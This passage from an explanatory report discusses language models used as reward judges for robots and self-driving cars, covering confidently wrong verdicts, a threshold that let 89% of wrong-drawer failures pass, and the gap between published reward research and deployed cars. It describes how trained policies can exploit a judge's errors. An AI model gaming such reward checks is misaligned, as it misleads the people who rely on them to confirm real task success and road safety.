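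Human review of uncertain cases has a similar weakness, because a judge can be confidently wrong. *VLAW* (2026) accepted a robot's attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false successes in a check of 40 hand-labelled attempts. People could review the attempts that such a threshold rejects, but they would not see the failures that pass it. When Luo and colleagues applied Robometer's recommended threshold of 0.6 to their drawer videos, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed, compared with 73% of real successes. Some of the reviewers' time is therefore better spent on confident verdicts, especially for kinds of plan that training has made more common.

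### Research papers and cars on the road

Researchers at Waymo, NVIDIA, Xiaomi, Li Auto and Toyota have all published work on rewards or driving metrics, but that doesn't mean the companies' cars use these methods. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Xiaomi's electric-car division, say they used the NAVSIM data strictly for academic research. They say *DriveReward* has potential for practical deployment, but list its single front camera and the lack of detailed route instructions in public data as obstacles. Shang and colleagues criticise Li Auto's *TrajHF* for focusing on driving style without explicitly considering safety.

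Ren and colleagues come closest to a deployed system, though they don't use a language model. One contact author has an address at the Chinese car maker Changan, and they write that their method makes it possible to send the improved model to customers' cars by software update. Their own tests of that model were in simulation.

Regulators can intervene over a car's behaviour, whatever produced it. NHTSA's objection to Tesla's rolling stops would apply equally to a car that had learned them from a reward. The study of Talk2Drive's failures organises its evidence around a safety argument, in which a developer makes claims about a system and supports each one. For a policy trained on a language model's labels, one claim might be that the car doesn't overtake queues at red lights. The language model's agreement with people on a test set would be weak evidence for this claim, because the claim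 is about the plans the car makes after training.
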